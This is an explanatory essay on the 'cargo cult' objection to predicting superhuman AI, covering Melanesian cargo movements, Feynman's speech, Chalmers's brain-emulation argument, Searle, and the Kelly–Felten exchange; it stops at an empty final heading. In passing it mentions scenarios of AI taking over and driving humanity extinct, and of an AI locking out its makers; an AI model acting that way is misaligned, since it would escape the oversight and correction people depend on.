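# Is the human brain a machine that can be copied? The "cargo cult" objection to predicting that AI will surpass human intelligence

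## What the dispute is about and what a cargo cult is

The cargo-cult objection is a criticism of the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day surpass human intelligence. Such superhuman AI would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who make the prediction argue that the brain is a physical thing that produces intelligence, so it is a kind of machine, and engineers should be able to build a machine like it and then improve on it. Critics compare this hope to a cargo cult, one of a group of religious movements in the South Pacific whose followers expected ships or aircraft to bring them Western goods. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel, suggested that believers in superhuman AI might likewise wait for it for decades, always certain that it was about to arrive. The computer scientist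 Edward Felten, replying in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* on a Princeton University blog, found it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would surpass ours eventually.

People on both sides tend to treat three questions as one: whether engineers can copy a brain, whether they must understand a brain before they can outperform it, and whether AI will surpass people. The answers depend on each other less than they seem to. A perfect copy of an average person's brain would think like an average person, so someone would still have to make the copy faster or better for it to exceed the human level. Even if engineers could never copy a brain, AI might surpass people by working differently, as a pocket calculator already does at arithmetic. A good enough scanner might copy a brain that nobody understood, and neuroscientists might one day understand the brain completely and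 still be unable to build one.

The prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence is about performance. Whether machines can have experiences is a serious but separate question. A chess program that beats the world champion has surpassed people at chess, whether or not it has any experience of playing. Someone can believe that no machine will ever feel anything and still expect machines to outdo every mathematician.

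### Neurons and neural networks

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres. When enough arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a longer fibre towards other cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron, and neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of changes in these strengths.

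A neural network is a computer program based on this general plan. It consists of many simple units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds the results and passes on a number of its own. Suppose a unit receives 3 through a connection of strength 0.5, and 1 through a connection of strength −1. The sum is 1.5 − 1, or 0.5. Under one common rule, a unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so this unit passes on 0.5.

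Training sets the strengths of the connections, so programmers do not choose them. The network starts with random strengths and produces an output for an example. A formula measures how far that output is from the desired one. The training procedure then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each strength would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. It repeats these steps with more examples for a very large number of rounds. The networks behind chatbots are first trained in this way to predict the next fragment of a text.

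Artificial neural networks leave out much of the brain's biology. Real neurons fire in pulses whose timing can matter, whereas a typical artificial unit passes on a number. Synapses use many different chemicals, and the branches of a neuron seem to do some processing themselves. Brains also grow new connections, lose old ones, and receive sensations and hormones from the body. Neuroscientists have not agreed on anything in the brain that corresponds to the training procedure, which makes a separate correction to every connection. Much of the dispute over neural networks is about whether these omissions matter.

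### Three senses of "understanding"

Critics often say that engineers cannot build intelligence because nobody understands the brain. "Understand" can mean at least three things here. Suppose a man wants to bake a loaf as good as his grandmother's. He *understands the example* if he knows exactly how she made hers, down to the flour, the starter and the hours of rising. He *understands the principles* if he knows that bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars and gives off gas, which the stretchy protein in the dough traps. He could then design a good loaf quite unlike hers, even if he had never watched her bake. He *understands the test* if he can tell a good loaf from a bad one by eating it. Even without the other two kinds of understanding, he can then bake batch after batch, changing something each time and keeping whatever tastes better.

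People baked leavened bread for thousands of years before nineteenth-century scientists worked out what yeast does, so they did not need to know the principles to bake well. For intelligence, understanding the example would mean knowing how the brain produces thought, and understanding the principles would mean having a general theory of what makes any system intelligent. Understanding the test means only being able to recognise a right answer or a job well done. The claim that nobody can surpass what they do not understand is far more plausible for some of these senses than for others. Training requires only a test, because it works by improving a score. It is much less obvious that a score could be enough to produce abilities as broad as a person's.

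### The movements in Melanesia

Melanesia is the part of the southwest Pacific that includes New Guinea, the Solomon Islands, Vanuatu (formerly the New Hebrides) and Fiji. European powers divided it among themselves in the nineteenth century. "Cargo" was the Pidgin English word for trade goods. The anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom's *Cargo cults* (2018) traces the standard definition of a cargo cult to a 1957 survey by the British scholar Peter Worsley. In the movements Worsley described, a prophet announces that a cataclysm will soon end the world, and that God, the ancestors or some other liberating power will then bring people all the goods they want and begin an age of bliss.

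Worsley's 1959 article in *Scientific American* traced one such movement, in western New Guinea, to a report from 1867. A better-known case is the "Vailala Madness" of Papua, which colonial officials first described around 1919. According to Lindstrom, its followers expected ancestral spirits to return on ghost steamships loaded with cargo. They destroyed ritual objects, took up marching and drilling, and acted out Australian tea parties at tables covered with flowers. On the island of Tanna, in the New Hebrides, a shadowy figure known as John Frum appeared in the late 1930s. He told people to return to dances and ceremonies that Presbyterian missionaries had tried to suppress, and he predicted that Americans would bring material help. American forces did bring such help when they landed in the islands in 1942 to build bases.

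Worsley thought these beliefs made good sense to people who had never seen a factory. As far as the islanders could tell, white men did no work. They wrote signs on scraps of paper and received shiploads of goods in return, while Melanesians laboured week after week for very little. The islanders reasonably concluded that their ancestors made the goods for Melanesians, and that the whites had learned some secret that let them seize the shipments. So they performed rituals, many of which copied European customs in the hope of finding the secret. When no cargo came, followers tended to look for an error in the ritual, and breakaway groups formed around a purer version. Worsley saw all this as a response to colonial rule, and expected it to fade as islanders built trade unions and political parties.

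Most anthropologists have since given up the label. Lindstrom notes that it started as an insult. Norris Mervyn Bird, a long-time colonial resident, used it in print in November 1945, in a letter about his fears of postwar unrest among New Guineans. The word "cult" belittles sincere beliefs, and "cargo" meant more than goods such as tinned meat and axes. Some scholars read the desire for cargo as a desire for dignity, or for an end to foreign rule. Another objection is that the term groups scores of movements (a 1979 count reached 185) that may have little in common. A few anthropologists still defend it as a useful basis for comparison.

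### The popular story against the record

In Kelly's version of the story, people on many isolated islands in Micronesia first encountered the outside world during the Second World War, when aircraft dropped food and goods and never returned. Islanders formed cults to pray for more, and "fifty years later" many were still waiting.

Very little of this account is accurate. The movements that Worsley and Lindstrom describe belong to Melanesia. Micronesia is a different region, to the north, and had been in contact with outsiders for four centuries by the time of the war. Portuguese navigators reached the islands of Yap and Ulithi in 1525, according to a history published by the government of the Federated States of Micronesia. Spain, Germany and Japan then ruled in turn, and under Japanese rule settlers came to outnumber the islanders by more than two to one. European powers had brought every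 island in Micronesia, however remote, under colonial control by the end of the 1800s, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The Americans also stayed after the war. The anthropologist Lin Poyer (1991), in *Micronesian Experiences of the War in the Pacific*, describes a massive influx of American goods and personnel as the fighting ended, followed by decades of American administration. The account also miscounts the time since the war, which by 2017 was more than seventy years.

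Kelly is not alone in this. Ken Shirriff, an engineer, compared the popular story with older reports in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025). He found that the movements began well before the war and that their followers expected ships far more often than planes. He also found that most online photographs said to show cargo cults show something else. One widely used picture of a straw aeroplane comes from a Japanese straw festival.

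Kelly is closer to the truth about the waiting, since some people did wait for a very long time. Shirriff recounts that when the broadcaster David Attenborough visited Tanna around 1960, he asked a local leader whether nineteen years was a long time to wait for John Frum. The man replied that Christians had been waiting two thousand years for Christ. In *Cargo cults chance and conspiracy*, the anthropologist Michael French Smith describes meeting followers of a movement on Manus, in Papua New Guinea, who in 2015 still awaited the return of a prophet who had died in 1991. Other movements became churches or regional political parties.

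None of this refutes Kelly's view of AI, which he supports on other grounds. He offered the comparison only as a possibility. It can still illustrate a good point even though its history is inaccurate, but it doesn't prove anything by itself.

### Feynman's runway, and two forms of the objection

The other popular source is *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address that the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) gave at the California Institute of Technology. Feynman described islanders who had seen military planes land with goods and wanted the planes to come back. They laid out runways with fires along the sides and put a man in a wooden hut, with wooden headphones and bamboo sticks for antennas. "The form is perfect," he said, but no airplanes land.

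This picture is also partly invented. Shirriff suspects that it came from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 Italian film with a cargo-cult scene that he believes the makers staged. A Los Angeles cinema showed the film two months before Feynman's speech, but Shirriff cannot prove that Feynman saw it. Islanders did build airstrips and imitation radio masts. Worsley reports that American troops arriving in the New Hebrides found people building airfields and docks for the magic planes and ships they expected. The mock radios, however, were usually meant to receive news of the coming millennium.

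Feynman was criticizing research, mainly in education and psychology, that looked like science but produced no results. He said it lacked integrity, by which he meant the habit of looking for every way one might be wrong and reporting it. His example was a 1937 experiment in which a researcher named Young tried to teach rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them. The rats kept going to the door where they had last found food. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor to block the rats' view of the room, but they could still tell the doors apart. He finally discovered that they were listening to the sound of the floor under their feet, so he set the corridor in sand. Feynman complained that later experimenters ignored all this and went on running rats as before, without knowing what they were measuring.

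The real movements often combined imitation with waiting. The islanders Worsley described sat in European clothes around tables set with bottles of flowers and watched for the ship. In the *waiting form* of the cargo-cult objection, Kelly charges that people expect superhuman AI on faith. In the *imitation form*, critics who follow Feynman say that engineers copy the outward form of a brain, with its web of connected units, but miss the causes that make a brain work. These critics think the missing ingredient is knowledge of how brains produce thought, whereas Feynman in 1974 thought it was honesty about evidence.

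A person can hold either charge without the other. Kelly does, since he writes that AI short of the superhuman kind is "already here, for real", and so accepts that some AI works. A critic of neural networks may think superhuman AI is possible once somebody finds out how brains produce intelligence. The two charges also depend on different evidence. To judge the waiting form, one has to look at the forecasters, their reasons and what they do when a predicted date passes. To judge the imitation form, one has to look at whether the machines work, because Feynman's complaint was that the planes do not land. Programmers have caused some confusion by using the phrase in nearly the opposite sense. Shirriff points out that in "cargo-cult programming" the code works but the programmer does not know why. Someone who calls a working neural network a cargo cult because nobody understands it is using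 the programmers' sense, and is no longer claiming that the network fails.

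## The argument from the brain as a machine to superhuman AI

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a careful version of the argument that believers in superhuman AI rely on. He broke it into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. One stage goes from the brain to AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The next goes from there to "AI+", his term for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI+ is close to superhuman AI, but Chalmers defines it by intelligence, while superhuman AI is defined by performance, and this difference matters when speed is taken into account.

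### From the brain to human-level AI

The argument begins with brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave roughly as that brain does.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

So human-level AI will exist before long, unless a disaster, a ban or plain lack of interest gets in the way.

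Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. A kidney is a machine in this sense, although nobody designed it and it runs no program. Every organ seems to work this way, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception.

He defends the second premise partly on principle, arguing that computers can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating those processes closely enough is a way of emulating any machine. He also notes that biologists keep learning more about living machinery and simulating more of it. An emulation would probably not have to follow every atom. It might store the state of each neuron and the strength of each synapse, work out which neurons fire in the next fraction of a millisecond, update its records and repeat. It would also have to alter the synapses as a living brain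 does, or the emulated person could never learn. Nobody knows how much more detail it would need.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as the original brain does. If the original could do algebra, the emulation can too. Some critics reply that human intelligence also depends on having a body and growing up in a culture. Chalmers accepts that they may be right. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, he suggests giving the emulation a robot body and companions, or simulating its surroundings as well, which would take more computing power.

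Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators, objected that nobody could design a mind better than ours without complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation might reach the human level with little theory. The engineers would have to know what each kind of part does, but not how the parts together produce thought.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries". He guesses that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and their capacity to change by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and one more for the body and its environment. He admits that these estimates rest on intuition. Someone could accept every premise and still think that people who expect an emulated brain within ten years are fooling themselves.

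### From human-level to superhuman AI

A copy of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original. To go further, Chalmers says, people need an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is the usual way to produce human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at conceiving them would not make them geniuses. Emulation is limited in the same way, because once it closely matches the brain, more accuracy only makes the match closer.

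The simplest proposal for filling this gap is speed. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a living brain would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. Chalmers does not count this as greater intelligence, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate. If intelligence is judged by performance, whether a faster mind is more intelligent depends on the task. A fast but ordinary mind would translate a long novel in a morning, but it might never find a proof that took a great mathematician to discover.

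Engineers would not have to emulate an ordinary mind, however. They could emulate the best physicist, surgeon and lawyer they could find, and run as many copies of each as their computers allowed. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He thinks it would be many levels beyond us even if its methods of reasoning were no better than ours. This seems right, so speed and numbers might be enough for superhuman performance without a cleverer kind of mind. But copies have a weakness that human teams lack, since a thousand copies of one chess player may all overlook the same move.

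Making the emulated brain larger is a less certain method. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but elephants are less intelligent, so extra neurons must at least be of the right kind and in the right places. Editing the emulation is also uncertain, because engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it would not know what to change. They could try a change, test it and restore the saved version if the result was worse. That would be far easier than experimenting on a living brain, but small changes might not lead to large improvements.

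Chalmers thinks emulation would need help from some other method. People might learn general principles from an emulated brain and build something quite different, or they might never emulate a brain at all. He considers machine learning, in which a system improves through training, a good candidate for an extendible method, because programmers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. If AI arrives by that route, the brain matters to the argument only as proof that a physical system can be intelligent.

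The method does not have to be extendible for ever, since modest progress beyond the best human would be enough for AI+. To reject this step, a critic would have to hold that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level. Neither seems likely. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and a computer has neither limit. Still, a method that produces human-level minds may not produce better ones. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument by imagining that people train a "superteacher", who trains still better teachers, until there is a "teaching explosion". We already know how to train ordinary teachers, but it is far from clear that doing more of the same would ever produce a superteacher. Similarly, the fact that brains are machines does not show that any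 particular method of making minds is extendible.

### What computational universality says about brains

Believers often support the emulation premise with computational universality, the principle that one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation another can, given enough time and memory. The mathematician Alan Turing described such a computer, the universal machine, in 1936. It stores a description of another machine as a list of instructions and follows them. This is why the same laptop can run both a calculator and a chess program. Kelly objects to the condition "given enough time and memory" because real machines have to work in real time.

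Even a universal computer cannot solve some precisely defined problems in every case, such as telling whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Turing's work also did not show that a computer can simulate a brain. The Church-Turing thesis, named after him and the logician Alonzo Church, is about what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Church and Turing's arguments for it do not support claims about simulating physical systems.

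People confuse the two claims so often that the philosopher Jack Copeland named the mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who has criticized the fallacy, was astonished to find it in his own published encyclopedia entry on AI. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* he quotes the entry as saying that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

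The confusion comes from treating mechanisms, computers and things that can be simulated as the same. A *mechanism* is a system whose parts interact in lawful ways to produce some result, as a kidney's do when it filters blood. A *computer* is a mechanism that carries out computations, such as a pocket calculator. Philosophers disagree about what counts as computation, but most want a definition that excludes rocks. Something is *simulable* if a computer can predict its behavior accurately enough for some purpose. Meteorologists simulate the weather, for example, even though the weather is not a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) makes the same point about rivers and ecosystems. Chalmers's argument requires the brain to be a mechanism that people can emulate. It does not require the brain to be a computer, so the dispute over whether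 the brain "really" computes does not affect it.

The argument that an ordinary computer could emulate the brain also assumes that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch, in an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), treats a principle of this kind as a consequence of the known laws of physics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the claim as an open question. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a standard wave equation can lead from a starting state that a computer can describe to a later one that no computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether that starting state could occur in nature.

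Two other difficulties are less serious than they look, because an emulation has to behave only roughly as the brain does. The first is that many physical quantities seem to vary smoothly, and a digital computer can only approximate them. The second is that chance events, which no program can predict, may affect what a brain does. A simulated die is good enough if it lands on each number about a sixth of the time, even though its throws don't match those of a real die. Similarly, an emulated chemist could be a good chemist without having the same thoughts that the original will go on to have.

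Another doubt is that a complete description of atoms may miss what matters. *Why no AGI?*, a blog post responding to Deutsch, argues for example that no arrangement of atoms could define a game, because almost any arrangement might be part of one. That is true, but a child can recognise a game without a definition. If neurons give the child that ability, a sufficiently good emulation of them would have it too.

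### Minds that no computer can run

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that no computer could ever emulate human thought. He and the philosopher J. R. Lucas start from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose say that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so cannot be following those rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by assuming that the rules are consistent. Nobody could check that for the vast set of rules that might describe a human brain, and people often contradict themselves.

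Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system that depends on quantum processes no computer can imitate. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a device that uses the same processes, since his own argument does not require AI to run on an ordinary computer. This answers the claim that superhuman AI is impossible, but engineers could no longer rely on universality and would first have to find the unknown physics and then learn to control it. If Penrose were right about the brain, "within centuries" might be too optimistic for emulation.

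A dualist could also deny that the brain is a machine, on the grounds that some part of the mind is not physical. This would threaten the argument only if the nonphysical part changed what neurons do in a way that no artificial system could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this stronger kind, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

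### Simulated fire does not burn

The philosopher John Searle made a different objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions, matches symbols by their shapes and passes out correct answers, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so no computer understands anything merely by running a program. He still thought machines could think, because he counted brains as machines, but he restricted thinking to brains and to machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains".

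Searle therefore accepts that the brain is a machine. He even thought it obvious that a computer could simulate one, though his reasoning relied on the Church-Turing fallacy. But he denies that the simulation would have a mind, because a simulation of digestion does not digest anything. Philosophers still dispute this. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* is that the line between a simulation and the real thing is not always clear. An artificial heart, for example, contains no living muscle but pumps blood.

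The prediction of superhuman AI is about performance, so it does not depend on how that argument is resolved. Searle's thought experiment requires the room to give correct answers. Chalmers sets the objection aside by defining intelligence, for his purposes, by behaviour alone.

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, doubts that computers will ever do what a general intelligence does. He writes in The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* that a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator is still in Melbourne, and that a computed fire does not set the computer alight. He thinks researchers who hope to create a mind by computing a model of one keep building simulators and wondering why they don't get a mind. He would rather build artificial brain tissue from the materials used to make computer chips. The tissue would reproduce the brain's electrical pulses and the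 electromagnetic fields through which, he says, neurons influence one another. He expects to learn how it works after building it, much as people cooked with fire long before they had a theory of combustion.

The natural reply is that thinking, unlike burning, produces information. A simulated fire gives off no heat, but if a computer simulates a pocket calculator multiplying 7 by 8, it produces 56, which is as correct as the calculator's own answer. Chess moves, translations and mathematical proofs are also information, and a proof is equally valid whether it comes from a neuron or a chip.

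Hales's own example of a flight simulator supports this reply. The simulator doesn't move the pilot anywhere, but it does show when the aircraft would stall and how much fuel it would burn. Pilots train in simulators because this information is good enough to use in a real cockpit. An autopilot goes further and sends its calculations to the controls of an actual plane. An emulated brain could be connected to the world in a similar way, with cameras for eyes and motors for muscles. Brains also do things besides processing information, such as releasing hormones into the blood, and an emulation would need extra equipment to do them. To run a laboratory experiment, it would need hands or human help. These needs would limit what the emulation could do alone, but they wouldn't make its reasoning any worse.

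The reply works only if the model includes everything that affects the answer, and Hales may be right to question that. If electromagnetic fields help determine which neurons fire, a model without them will produce the wrong pulses and so the wrong thoughts. Modelers could fix this by adding the fields, as designers of flight simulators add turbulence, though this could require far more computation. To show that the model would still fail, Hales would need evidence that the fields do something no computer can calculate, and his comparison with fire provides none.

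### Why resemblance is not enough

Chalmers's argument relies on emulation, which is supposed to reproduce the processes that cause a brain's behaviour closely enough for the same behaviour to follow. It is easily confused with the much weaker argument that neural networks will become intelligent because they resemble brains, which are intelligent. A resemblance might preserve none of the processes that cause behaviour. A shop-window dummy, for example, cannot talk, although it resembles a person more closely than a neural network resembles a brain.

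The imitation form of the cargo-cult objection is a good answer to the weaker argument but a poor one to the emulation argument. Feynman's wooden headphones had the shape of headphones but lacked the parts that receive a signal, whereas an emulation is meant to copy the parts that make the brain work. Engineers could leave out something essential and still believe they had built an emulation, but they would discover the mistake when it failed to behave like the original. Until a model passed this test, calling it an emulation would not show that it was one.

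The networks that companies train today are not attempts to emulate anyone's brain, so Chalmers's first stage gives no reason to expect any particular network to become intelligent. It suggests only that intelligence does not require anything beyond physics. A prediction that a trained network will surpass people needs other evidence, above all of what such networks can do and how they improve.

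## Kevin Kelly's case that superhuman AI is a myth

In an April 2017 essay, Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that the people who expected superhuman AI soon had no evidence for it. He was answering the question that audiences asked him most often, which was whether computers would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. He noted that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates thought this might well happen, and that nine experts on a recent panel had all called superhuman intelligence inevitable and not far away. Kelly was attacking the scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, goes on improving itself and takes over, which is more dramatic than the prediction that AI will surpass people some day.

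### Five assumptions and five "heresies"

Kelly attributes five assumptions to the believers and answers with five counter-claims, which he calls heresies.

| What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
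| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs |

The two columns do not match exactly. The first assumption is about how fast AI is improving, while the counter-claim beside it is about what intelligence is. Kelly addresses speed under his fourth heading, where he says that only the resources going into AI are growing exponentially. In the third row, the counter-claim that something is expensive does not contradict the assumption that it is possible.

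Kelly thinks people imagine intelligence as a kind of loudness, which rises from a small animal to a genius and could keep rising far beyond that. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Bacteria are as highly evolved as we are, because they too have three billion years of successful reproduction behind them. Zoologists also cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly's favourite example is the squirrel, which by his account remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, although it is unintelligent in most other ways.

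The second heresy follows from this picture. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), Kelly granted that the human mind can solve more kinds of problems than any other we have met. In 2017 he placed the human mind in a corner of the space of possible minds, because evolution fitted it for survival on one planet. He argued that a machine built to do everything would face the usual engineering trade-off and, like a Swiss army knife, do many jobs passably but none very well. A writer for The New Atlantis, who was not a great fan of Kelly's futurism, praised him for attacking the habit of treating intelligence as a single, bounded thing.

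Kelly argues that the material a mind is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do fast enough to be useful, so only a mind made of something like living tissue would think much as we do. Engineers might grow such tissue, but he sees less reason to do so the closer it comes to a real brain, since people can already make a human in nine months. He expects large silicon minds to be very unlike ours, and considers this their main advantage.

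His fourth argument is that all physical quantities, such as temperature and speed, have limits, so intelligence probably has one too. He asks how anyone knows that this limit is far above human intelligence, or that we have not already reached it. His last argument is against what he calls *thinkism*, the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for cells to grow and for someone to build a particle collider.

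### From "no evidence" to "myth"

Kelly first says that the five assumptions might turn out to be true, but that nothing supports them yet. He then argues that if the expectation of a superhuman takeover depends on five unsupported assumptions, it is "more akin to a religious belief". By the end of the essay, he describes superhuman AI as a mythical figure like Superman.

The word "myth" can mean a belief held without evidence or a false belief. Kelly argues for the first, but a reader could easily take him to mean the second. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only when evidence should have turned up by now. Looking into your kitchen and seeing nothing rules out an elephant, but not a mouse. If superhuman AI was still decades away in 2017, there need not have been any obvious sign of it. At most, one would have expected to see machines overtaking people at one task after another,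 and Kelly agreed that this was happening.

His argument works better against the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable, which the nine experts had made and nobody in 2017 had good enough evidence to support. Kelly wrote that he could be wrong, that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of "some kind of AI singularity", meaning runaway growth of machine intelligence, was "greater than zero", though he thought it highly unlikely. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern what we do about the climate or our cities. He also agreed with people who worried about superhuman AI that engineers should work out how to make it friendly.

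The asteroid comparison makes Kelly's estimate look firmer than it is. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid hits the Earth by counting craters and tracking orbits. Kelly had no such record for AI and gave no number. "Highly unlikely" was his own judgment, which depended on the five heresies.

### A delivery that never comes

Kelly mentions cargo cults only in the second-to-last paragraph of his essay. The comparison became better known than its length would suggest, partly because the essay's subtitle, as Felten quotes it, began with "The AI Cargo Cult". The copy on Kelly's blog, The Technium, is titled simply *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

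In that paragraph, Kelly imagines people a century from now looking back at our time as the moment when believers began their long wait for a superhuman AI loaded with goods of unimaginable value. He takes the comparison no further. He does not say that AI will fail because engineers do not understand the brain, and anyone who cites him for that view has probably confused him with Feynman.

It would have been a strange thing for him to say, because earlier in the essay he uses aircraft to make the opposite point. Flapping wings inspired the inventors of flying machines, but they ended up with a propeller bolted to a fixed wing, which exists nowhere in nature. Kelly calls this "alien flying", and he expects engineers to invent alien ways of thinking too. Many would be small and specialised, perhaps useful only in statistics, but others would be complex enough to help us solve problems we cannot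 solve alone. The usual reply to the cargo-cult objection is that aircraft outperform birds without copying them, and Kelly accepts its premise.

Kelly denies that any one machine will do everything better than we do. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is true, but machines still replaced many weavers and porters, because factory owners could buy different machines for different tasks. If one AI system surpassed the best lawyers, another the best mathematicians, and so on through nearly all intellectual work, most people would say that AI had surpassed human intelligence. Kelly could still say that no superhuman AI existed. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count the machines one by one or all together. The more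 substantial part is about whether AI could also choose the right system for each job and combine the results. That is intellectual work too, and if only people could do it, they would keep an important advantage.

### Felten's reply

Felten answered that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true, since "it only needs to outperform us". His argument holds up well for each heresy.

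Intelligence may have many dimensions, but a machine could surpass us on every one, just as a professional baseball player is better than Felten at every skill the game requires. Kelly's first heresy also claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If that were true, nobody could predict that AI will become smarter than humans. But a forecaster can avoid the phrase by listing tasks and predicting that machines will do them better than people.

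The trade-off between breadth and skill applies to people too. A family car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than any runner and carries more than any porter. Similarly, a general-purpose AI might be worse than specialised machines at every task but still better than humans at all of them.

If reproducing human thinking costs too much, that weakens only the forecasts that rely on brain emulation. Kelly himself expects silicon minds to think in their own way.

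A limit on intelligence would stop AI from surpassing humans only if it were close to the human level. The speed of light is a limit on how fast anything can travel, but it is too high to stop a train from overtaking a horse.

Even if progress needs more than intelligence, a superhuman AI could exist for years before it cured a disease. Kelly says that inventing better minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. Needing these could delay superhuman AI considerably without preventing it.

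So only the claim about meaning rules out superhuman AI, though stronger versions of two other heresies would too. One is that humans are already at or near the maximum in almost every kind of thinking. Kelly raises this only as a question, and it fits badly with his statement that calculators and search engines already exceed us in some respects. The other is that trade-offs are so severe that no machine or combination of machines could beat people across nearly all tasks. Kelly offers no evidence for a trade-off that limits machines but not humans.

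Felten was defending a weaker prediction than the one Kelly had attacked. Kelly's heresies are stronger objections to a sudden takeover by a single machine that solves everything at once than to Felten's prediction. Felten did not expect such a takeover either. He thought machine intelligence might well surpass ours within his readers' lifetimes, but gradually, as machines that remained a bundle of separate skills overtook people on more and more dimensions. Kelly predicted almost the same for the near future. They disagree about whether people will always do some things better than machines.

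### What Kelly has kept

Kelly has long thought AI important. In *A New Kind of Mind* (2010), he wrote that a cheap artificial mind able to learn and improve itself would disrupt our lives hundreds of times more than electricity had. *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI* (2014) already made several of his 2017 arguments. He said that AI was improving steadily but not exponentially, which gave people decades to prepare, and that people would reprogram an AI if they disliked its decisions. He thought an AI that locked out its makers was possible, but so was one that anyone could change.

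In that essay, Kelly used "myth" in a different sense. He observed that people stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it, so "real" AI always remains in the future. He repeats this complaint in the final paragraph of the 2017 essay, immediately after discussing cargo cults. Kelly thus gives two different reasons why AI might always seem to lie in the future. Believers may be waiting for something that will not come, or AI may keep arriving and people may keep calling it something else.

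He kept most of the heresies in *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted on his blog in August 2025 with a note saying that it still held up. He says that there will be many species of AI, that none will think like a human, and that only the inputs are growing exponentially. He also says that companies would need five to ten years to absorb the AI they already had even if it never improved again, and he concludes from all this that "We have time."

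Kelly has also kept the religious comparison. In an interview that Nils Gilman (2026) describes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he said there was something to the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which jokingly likens the singularity to the moment when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven. He complained that people say AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with nothing in between. He added that a singularity is visible only in retrospect, so an AI singularity will always seem to be about to happen. Language was a singularity, he said, but no caveman knew at the time that talking would reorganise human society.

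This last remark weakens the cargo-cult comparison. An islander would have recognized a cargo ship when it docked, but if people can live through a singularity without noticing, they may still be waiting for one after it has happened. Kelly weakened the comparison further in *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*, an early 2026 essay on why science fiction foresaw robots but missed the internet. He writes that AI, which is now "beginning to finally hatch", was more widely anticipated before it arrived than any other technology. He means AI in general, not superhuman AI. But he also mentions that people may have longed for flying machines even earlier, and they did eventually get them, so a long wait is little evidence of whether a technology will arrive.

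### What has changed

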